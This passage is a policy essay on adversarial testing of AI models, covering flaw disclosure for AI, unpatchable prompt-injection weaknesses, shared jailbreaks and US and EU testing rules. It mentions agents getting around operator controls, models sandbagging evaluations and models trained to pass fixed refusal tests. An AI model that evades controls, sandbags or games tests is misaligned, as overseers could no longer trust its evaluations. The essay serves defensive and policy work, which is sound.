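The hash doesn't show that the summary is fair, so outsiders depend on the reviewer to check that. The reviewer should list what they compared and be free to publish an objection, and the developer shouldn't be able to replace them for objecting. Assessors can also publish under their own name. SecureBio, independently of OpenAI, published a report on its pre-release test of GPT-5.5, which lets readers compare two accounts of the same model.

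Accidents during tests need a separate report. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for when an agent gets around its operator's controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes steps from detecting an incident to notifying the government. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want near misses reported too, and recommend giving the public details as early as feasible, where appropriate. Near misses are worth reporting because the next developer may have the same gap in its test environment.

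### Coordinated disclosure in software

A tester who finds a serious flaw shouldn't wait for the final report. In software, the usual procedure is coordinated disclosure, which means telling the people who can fix the flaw first and the public later. Two international standards guide vendors. ISO/IEC 29147 explains how to receive reports and publish warnings, and ISO/IEC 30111 explains how to investigate and fix flaws. A typical case goes like this:

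1. The finder sends the vendor a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. The vendor confirms the flaw and prepares a fix. If the flaw affects several vendors, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can bring them together.
3. The vendor releases the fix with a public warning. The flaw usually gets a CVE number, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name.
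4. The finder publishes the technical details.

Vendors may be slow to fix a flaw that nobody else knows about, even though attackers could discover it too. Many finders therefore set a deadline after which they will publish the details. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days. If a vendor releases a fix by then, the team generally waits another 30 days before publishing details, so that users can install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days. Since 2025, Project Zero has also publicly named the affected product about a week after reporting a flaw to the vendor, without giving technical details.

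### Flaw reports for AI

AI researchers had no established routine for reporting flaws. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google DeepMind, told a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) that penetration testers have rules about whom to tell and when, whereas he wrote a paper about an AI flaw and put it online. He said he also didn't know whom to tell about a flaw in a model that many other companies had built into their products.

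*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre of MIT and researchers at Stanford and a dozen other institutions, proposed a system for reporting flaws in AI. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) summarises its three parts: a standard report form with rules for good-faith testing, safe harbours for researchers, and a Disclosure Coordination Center. The centre would keep a public record of known flaws and what developers had done about them. Longpre complained that reports tended either to get lost in a developer's inbox or to appear on social media as public shaming.

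*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Their forms had between seven and 53 fields. Only three systems let people report anonymously, and eight shared or coordinated reports with other organisations. Developers said they needed to know the model's version and how and where the user had accessed it, but most forms recorded only the model's name or left the rest to free text. Only two recorded whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, which recipients need to know to decide how fast to act.

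The FLARE-AI reporting system starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already happened, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form sends the finder to the proper authorities and stops, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. For other flaws, the form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. The finished report is machine-readable, and the finder chooses who receives it.

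FLARE-AI is a sensible design, but it hasn't yet been shown to get more flaws reported or fixed. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), it was a demonstration as of 1 July 2026 and delivered reports to only a few organisations.

A better form also doesn't help if the developer denies there is a flaw. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes counting any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and scope as a flaw, and having an adjudication process decide which reports are valid. This would work best when the developer has described the model's purpose precisely, because otherwise the adjudicators would have to decide what the model is for.

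### Flaws with no patch

A 90-day deadline assumes that the developer can finish a fix in 90 days. For AI flaws that nobody can patch, Sinha and colleagues recommend longer timelines and coordination among more organisations. Extra time is useful if the developer has a plan for it, but an extension without an end date lets the developer keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

Finders can treat a general weakness and a specific attack differently, as software security does. Its CWE list names general kinds of weakness, while each CVE number refers to one flaw in particular products. In AI, following instructions hidden in emails is a general weakness, and one email that works on one assistant is a specific attack. A developer may be able to block that email within days, so the finder can set a short deadline for it. The general weakness may last for years, and there is little reason to keep it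 secret. Customers need to hear about it soon so they can limit what their assistants are allowed to do.

When no fix is possible, the finder can still ask the developer to block the known attack, warn its customers, and explain the remaining risk by the deadline. The finder could then publish the kind of weakness and its severity but hold back the working prompt. If the prompt gets the system to help with a weapon, it may never be safe to publish.

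Timm and colleagues found many vulnerabilities in some of the systems they tested. If many attacks exploit the same weak point, a single report that describes the pattern and gives a few examples would save everyone time and be more useful to the developer than a separate report on each. Keeping one of those attacks secret would protect hardly anybody.

With an open-weight model, delaying publication gives companies that run their own copies time to add filters. Once they have had a reasonable chance to do so, waiting longer achieves little, and the finder's decision depends mainly on whether publishing the method would help defenders more than attackers.

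### Flaws that several developers share

An attack that works on one model often works on others, so telling only one developer leaves the rest exposed. For example, after OpenAI fixed the vulnerability that allowed training data to be extracted, the same technique worked on Google's models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. Whoever finds a flaw therefore has to contact each developer separately, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that filing reports with a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

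Timing is harder when an attack affects several developers. If one developer blocks it in a week and announces the fix, attackers can try the same method on everyone else. The finder should set one publication date for all of them and tell them that an early announcement would put other companies' users at risk. A coordinator can help enforce the date and find affected developers the finder missed. The date shouldn't depend on the slowest company, because then any one of them could delay publication forever.

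Each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. The first message can name the kind of weakness and ask for a secure contact, and the working prompt can follow once somebody suitable replies. Developers should pass the warning on to the companies that use their models, since they know who their customers are and the finder usually doesn't. A central collection of unfixed flaws would also attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports on its servers by default, but the organisations that receive them still have to keep them safe.

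## Who sets the rules

An assessor can ask for 20 working days, a model without safeguards and full control of the report, but the developer can usually refuse. Whether it has to agree depends on who wrote the rules and the consequences of breaking them. As of early December 2026, an EU law requires adversarial testing of the most powerful models, and California requires large developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them. Most other rules are voluntary.

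### Six kinds of rule-maker

| Who writes the rules | What they ask of an adversarial assessment | What happens if a developer ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, in their own safety frameworks | Whatever tests the company promises | Bad publicity and, for large developers in California, a possible fine |
| Frontier Model Forum, the industry body | Advice on when to bring in outsiders and for what | No legal penalty |
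| Evaluators' associations | Minimum terms, such as AEF-1's on access and time | Evaluators can refuse the job or disclose the shortfall |
| Standards bodies | Shared methods and records | Nothing, unless a law or contract refers to the standard |
| Government institutes | Guidance, and tests that developers agree to | No legal penalty |
| Legislators | Testing, disclosure, or registration of auditors | Fines, and in the EU limits on selling the model |

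A developer's framework usually names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, the tests for them, and the safeguards required for each result. The company can write the framework quickly and with inside knowledge, but it also sets the standard its own models must meet.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, leaves developers similar freedom. It says the right mix of outside assessment depends on how close a model is to a dangerous level of ability, how people will use it, what expertise the developer has, and which risks matter. These factors are sensible, but the developer judges all four. A company that elicits its model's abilities poorly will conclude that the model is far from that level, and so that the company has less need of outside assessors, who might find the error.

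Evaluators can't yet counter this with the authority of an established profession. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) calls outside checks of AI systems fragmented and largely ad hoc.

In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC were still developing a standard for AI red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-7. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, is already in use, but it covers how an organisation manages its AI work. A company can be certified under it without anyone having attacked its model.

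Government institutes have also started with easier subjects. The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves red teaming for a possible later document. The group was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until about 2025, and its new name reflects a shift toward the science of measurement. Better measurement would help any regulator, but the guidance doesn't require developers to give anyone access to measure their systems.

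### The legal position in early December 2026

| Measure | Status | Effect on testing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force and enforceable | Developers of the most powerful models must test them adversarially |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act | Sets out elicitation, time and outside evaluators |
| California SB 53 | In force | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
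| California SB 813 | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with criteria due by 1 May | The state will recognise expert verifiers, but nobody has to hire one |
| California AB 1405 | Signed; registry due by 1 December 2027, ban on unregistered audits from 2029 | Auditors of legal compliance must register and meet independence rules |
| California's November recommendations | Proposed | Licensed verifiers would have to test models throughout development |
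| White House accord | Voluntary | Signatories agree to internal controls and outside assessors |

Elsewhere in the United States, Illinois has a measure called SB 315. The Frontier Act is a bill in Congress and won't bind anyone unless it passes.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks.

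These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and restrict its availability on the EU market or withdraw it.

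The Act doesn't set the number of hours or say who should do the testing. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in much of this. It asks signatories for:

- elicitation that matches what realistic misusers could manage and reduces the chance that the model sandbags
- enough time for the evaluation team, with 20 business days given as adequate for most evaluations
- evaluations by qualified independent outsiders as well as by the company's own staff
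- free access for outside evaluators after release, and a promise not to sue those who keep to the agreed conditions

The Network notes that Appendix 3 of the Code also requires evaluations to show internal validity (the test supports the conclusion drawn from it), external validity (the result holds in the real world) and reproducibility (someone else can repeat the work). External validity would be hard to show for a jailbreak contest that ends on an arbitrary date.

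A signatory can go without outside evaluators if its model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it has to treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. There are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, so the second exception could matter a good deal. The European think tank interface had urged the EU and its member states to use grants and competitions to build a supply of assessors. A larger supply would also make it harder for a company to claim that it couldn't find one.

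Signing the Code is optional, but the duty to test under Article 55 is binding. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must show in some other way that it complies. The Code gives the most useful details on how to test, and following them is one accepted way to comply.

### What California requires

California's *SB 53*, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors, and the report published with a new model must state how far they were involved. A developer that used no outside assessors could apparently comply by saying so.

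An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. Lawmakers removed the audit requirement in response to opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

Because the law punishes companies for breaking their own promises, it gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. A developer that promises 300 hours of red teaming per model breaks its word if it stops at 250, but a promise of "appropriate testing" is hard to prove broken. The strength of this incentive depends largely on how strictly the state reads these documents. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and 12 co-authors, including Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, argue that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will matter well beyond the state.

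Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates a class of expert assessors called independent verification organisations, which a state agency will recognise once they show they can assess the risks of AI systems. Under the final text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one, and the agency must state publicly that its criteria aren't an endorsement of any AI system. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as a voluntary framework.

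The verifiers may take payment at market rates from the developer they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This condition prevents the most direct kind of pressure, but the developer can still choose its verifier, which was also a weakness of the Common Criteria.

AB 1405 sets mandatory rules for auditors but not for developers. Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, describes its main terms. From 2029, only auditors on California's register may carry out a "covered AI audit" in the state. Auditors can't review their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the client within the past 12 months. They must keep their reports for ten years. An auditor who breaks the rules can be removed from the register and referred to the attorney general.

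Nine days after Newsom signed these laws, his *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) moved the deadline for the verifiers' criteria forward from January 2028 to May 2027 and set a December 2027 deadline for the register. It also asked for advice on stronger measures, such as placing verifiers inside every large developer and having them check that each frontier model has a working off switch.

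The advice came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the main proposals, under which the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and gain the power to limit the use of AI systems to design their successors. CalMatters reports that developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and that whistleblower protections would cover more people, including contractors. The proposals are not yet binding. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

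An emergency shutdown would be the most drastic consequence in any of these schemes. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order when the danger passed.

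An adversarial assessment will rarely justify an emergency shutdown order. If testers find a universal jailbreak for biological requests, they have shown that a safeguard is weak, but not that someone is about to use the jailbreak. Delaying the release or requiring a fix and a retest would be more useful, so the new law would also need to grant these lesser powers.

### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on AI companies' promises. The White House accord of 29 September asks them to monitor risks, set up internal controls, and have outside auditors or evaluators check whether the controls work. A committee of independent board members is supposed to oversee the findings and the company's response.

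The accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess or what independence means. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A firm might even review controls it had helped design. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but her criticism is correct. The accord leaves the company and whomever it hires to make nearly every choice discussed so far, from the attacker to the stopping rule.

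### Auditing the paperwork or testing the model

Several of these measures concern audits, which might not include any attack on the model. California's two laws define a covered AI audit as a check on the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that a red team will test every new model for cyber misuse before release. A compliance auditor would ask for the red team's report, check its date, and confirm that a manager read it and acted on it, while a tester would try to get the model to write an attack. If the framework promised nothing more, the developer could pass the audit with a two-hour test by an intern. It could also fail the audit over a missing signature, even if its model had withstood a month of expert attacks.

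Testing and auditing are both useful. A tester sees one version of the model for a few weeks, while an auditor can find out whether the company tests every version and whether anyone overrules the results. An audit of OpenAI's alert procedures might have caught the weakness behind the Hugging Face breach sooner than another jailbreak test. But a customer who reads that a model has "passed an independent audit" may well assume that somebody tried to break it.

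AB 1405 requires each audit report to state its scope and limits. The register doesn't appear to cover someone who jailbreaks a chatbot and publishes the result, because that person isn't auditing a company's controls.

SB 813 could narrow the gap, because its verifiers have to show that they can assess a model's risks and not just the company's records. It also directs the agency to accept earlier audits that satisfy its requirements, to avoid duplicate work. Mondaq's list of candidates includes audits under ISO 42001 and SOC 2, a common examination of a company's security controls. Those could save time on questions about management, but accepting one in place of an attack on the model would be a mistake. The accountants' association AICPA and the company AIUC have announced a product that combines a SOC 2 examination with technical tests of AI agents that the assessors repeat every quarter.

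Liability pushes auditors toward checking paperwork. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, cites a suggestion that if auditors can be sued for false assurance, audits should come as close as possible to a yes-or-no question. Whether a company ran the test it promised is such a question, but whether the red team tried hard enough is a matter of judgment. If a law makes auditors liable without agreed methods for testing, they may therefore mostly check that the promised tests were run, rather than how thorough they were.

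### Developers know the most and grade themselves

Developers argue, with some reason, that nobody else knows enough to write detailed rules. They see a model's weaknesses first, and they can change a test in an afternoon.

Developers also decide whether they have passed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework". The two laws do less about this than the quotation implies, because they still allow developers to assess themselves. They establish who is qualified to do outside assessments if a later law requires them.

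Requiring outside assessment doesn't give assessors the resources to work independently either. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 of computing credit. OpenAI supplied the credit free, and the analysis ran on a model from the same family as the agents under investigation. A law that guarantees access but doesn't provide a computing budget would leave the next investigator asking the developer for credit again.

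### Legislators can compel but are slow

SB 813 shows how long the legislative process can take and how much a bill can change during it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarizes each version.

1. In the 2025 version, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model then hurt someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim could show otherwise.
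2. A later version dropped the presumption and gave a new state commission the job of choosing the verifiers. In one form, described in a California Assembly analysis, the commission would also have written two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety.
3. The final law has no commission and no state safety standards. An existing agency writes criteria for the verifiers. If someone sues, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

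Dropping the presumption was an improvement. Under the first version, a developer that found a lenient certifier would have gained protection in court against the people its model harmed, much as banks once used certificates against customers who disputed a payment. Under the final version, a court can ask what the auditors examined. For example, an audit of weapons risks shouldn't much help the defense of a developer sued over a chatbot's advice to a suicidal teenager.

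The timetable is harder to defend. Early in 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate continued, the length would grow about tenfold between the signing of SB 813 and the original deadline for the verifiers' criteria, and still about threefold by the new deadline. Any test written into the statute in September 2026 would probably be too easy before the first verifier applied.

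This is a stronger argument against putting test methods in a statute than against legislation in general, because some rules go out of date slowly. A rule that the developer must give evaluators the release candidate at least 20 business days before release would make as much sense for a model ten times as capable.

### Fixed tests and training to the test

If every developer had to pass the same test, buyers and regulators could compare the results. But developers would also know what to train for. A model may refuse all 500 prompts in an official set and still comply when someone rewords them. Once the model was certified, its developer would have little reason to test it further.

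It helps to decide which parts of an assessment must be the same for every model. In its guidance on automated tests, the Network recommends always scoring answers with the same criteria, but says prompts and settings may differ between models if the aim is to bring out what each can do. For a red team, this would mean fixing the goals, hours, access and definition of success, and letting the testers choose their attacks. Keeping the exact goals secret until the test makes it harder to train a model for them, and the Network suggests something similar for benchmark questions.

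Requiring comparable numbers can also distort what gets tested. The Network warns that automating tests creates pressure to measure what a machine can easily score. A regulator that wants a figure for every model may get a precise refusal rate but no information on whether a chatbot makes a delusional user's condition worse.

### A warning about mandates

The most thorough criticism of mandates comes from people who favour outside assessment. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend, and that there is little agreement on which risks are most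 important. A law could therefore oblige companies to buy a service that doesn't yet work well.

New York City's law on AI hiring tools applies only when a tool largely replaces or substantially assists human judgement, so an employer can decide that its own tool falls outside the law because a manager still makes the final choice.

California's November report is open to the second complaint. It covers only catastrophic risk, which state law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, for example through a cyberattack. It leaves out discrimination, job losses and harm to children's mental health. Its co-authors reply that a system of qualified auditors for catastrophic risk will make it easier to test for other harms later. The licences, conflict-of-interest rules and right of access could carry over, but the auditors couldn't, because a team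 hired to test for pathogens doesn't know how to judge a conversation with a depressed 15-year-old. The state would need to fund that expertise separately, and could easily put off doing so.

The objection that companies will do only the minimum applies to any mandate, but that minimum can still be better than current practice. SecureBio's four days with Astra were also a minimum, set by the developer. Whether a mandate improves on this depends on how much it requires and whether anyone checks compliance.

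### Dividing the work

Lawmakers don't have to choose between writing the tests themselves and leaving them to developers. The November report proposes that the state set the standards and that licensed verifiers turn them into test procedures, run the tests and send unredacted findings to the regulator. A workable division might look like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | How often it should change |
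|---|---|---|
| Which harms matter, and how much risk is acceptable | Legislators and a regulator, after hearing from the people at risk | Every few years |
| Minimum access, time and independence | Legislators | Rarely |
| Who is qualified to test | The regulator, through practical exams | Licences renewed every year or two |
| Goals, effort and scoring rules | A standing group of experts, in a public document | Every few months |
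| The attacks themselves | The assigned testers | During every test |
| Whether the model may be released | The developer, or the regulator if the result is over the limit | After every test |

How much risk people should accept is a political question, and red-teamers have no special authority to answer it. But a legislature can't keep up with techniques for attacking filters, which change from month to month. The Common Criteria separated political and technical questions in a similar way, with governments licensing the laboratories, and its history suggests where this separation could fail for AI assessments.

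The standard may be too vague to test. If it said "Developers shall prevent catastrophic misuse", each verifier would have to decide what that meant, and developers would prefer the verifier with the most lenient interpretation. A precise standard may cost more to check than lawmakers realise. Suppose the rule is that a skilled criminal working alone for a week must have less than a 5% chance of getting a usable attack plan out of the model. Testers would have to run 59 separate week-long campaigns, all of them unsuccessful, to show this with 95% confidence. That is 2,360 hours of work, or $236,000 at $100 an hour. If the limit were 1%, they would need 299 campaigns and about $1.2 million. The largest developers can afford either, though it may be impossible to find 299 skilled testers who haven't discussed their methods with each other. The experts who maintain the testing methods should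 therefore review a draft standard before it becomes law and say what testing it would require.

Developers may also capture the group that writes the methods. SB 813 requires the agency's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers have knowledge that outsiders lack, and rivals may notice when one of them argues for a rule that favors its own company, but they all benefit from tests that every company can pass. It would be safer to let the engineers advise but reserve the final vote for people who don't work for the companies being tested. The group should also publish its reasons whenever it makes a test easier.

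Finally, the regulator may not be able to tell good work from bad. If it just collects reports, it will learn that a verifier was careless only after something has gone wrong. It needs a small technical staff who can repeat a sample of the tests, and the power to send a second verifier without the developer's permission. This is the most expensive part of the arrangement, and the part a state short of money is most likely to cut. The report suggests a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public computing service.

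With those conditions, a divided system is better than either a detailed statute or self-regulation, at least for the few developers whose models could do the most damage. It would be excessive for a shop that uses an AI agent to handle refunds, where ordinary contracts and consumer law could reasonably be enough. A legislature could require access, testing time and disclosure of the developer's editing rights now, before testing methods mature, because these would make almost any competent test more informative.
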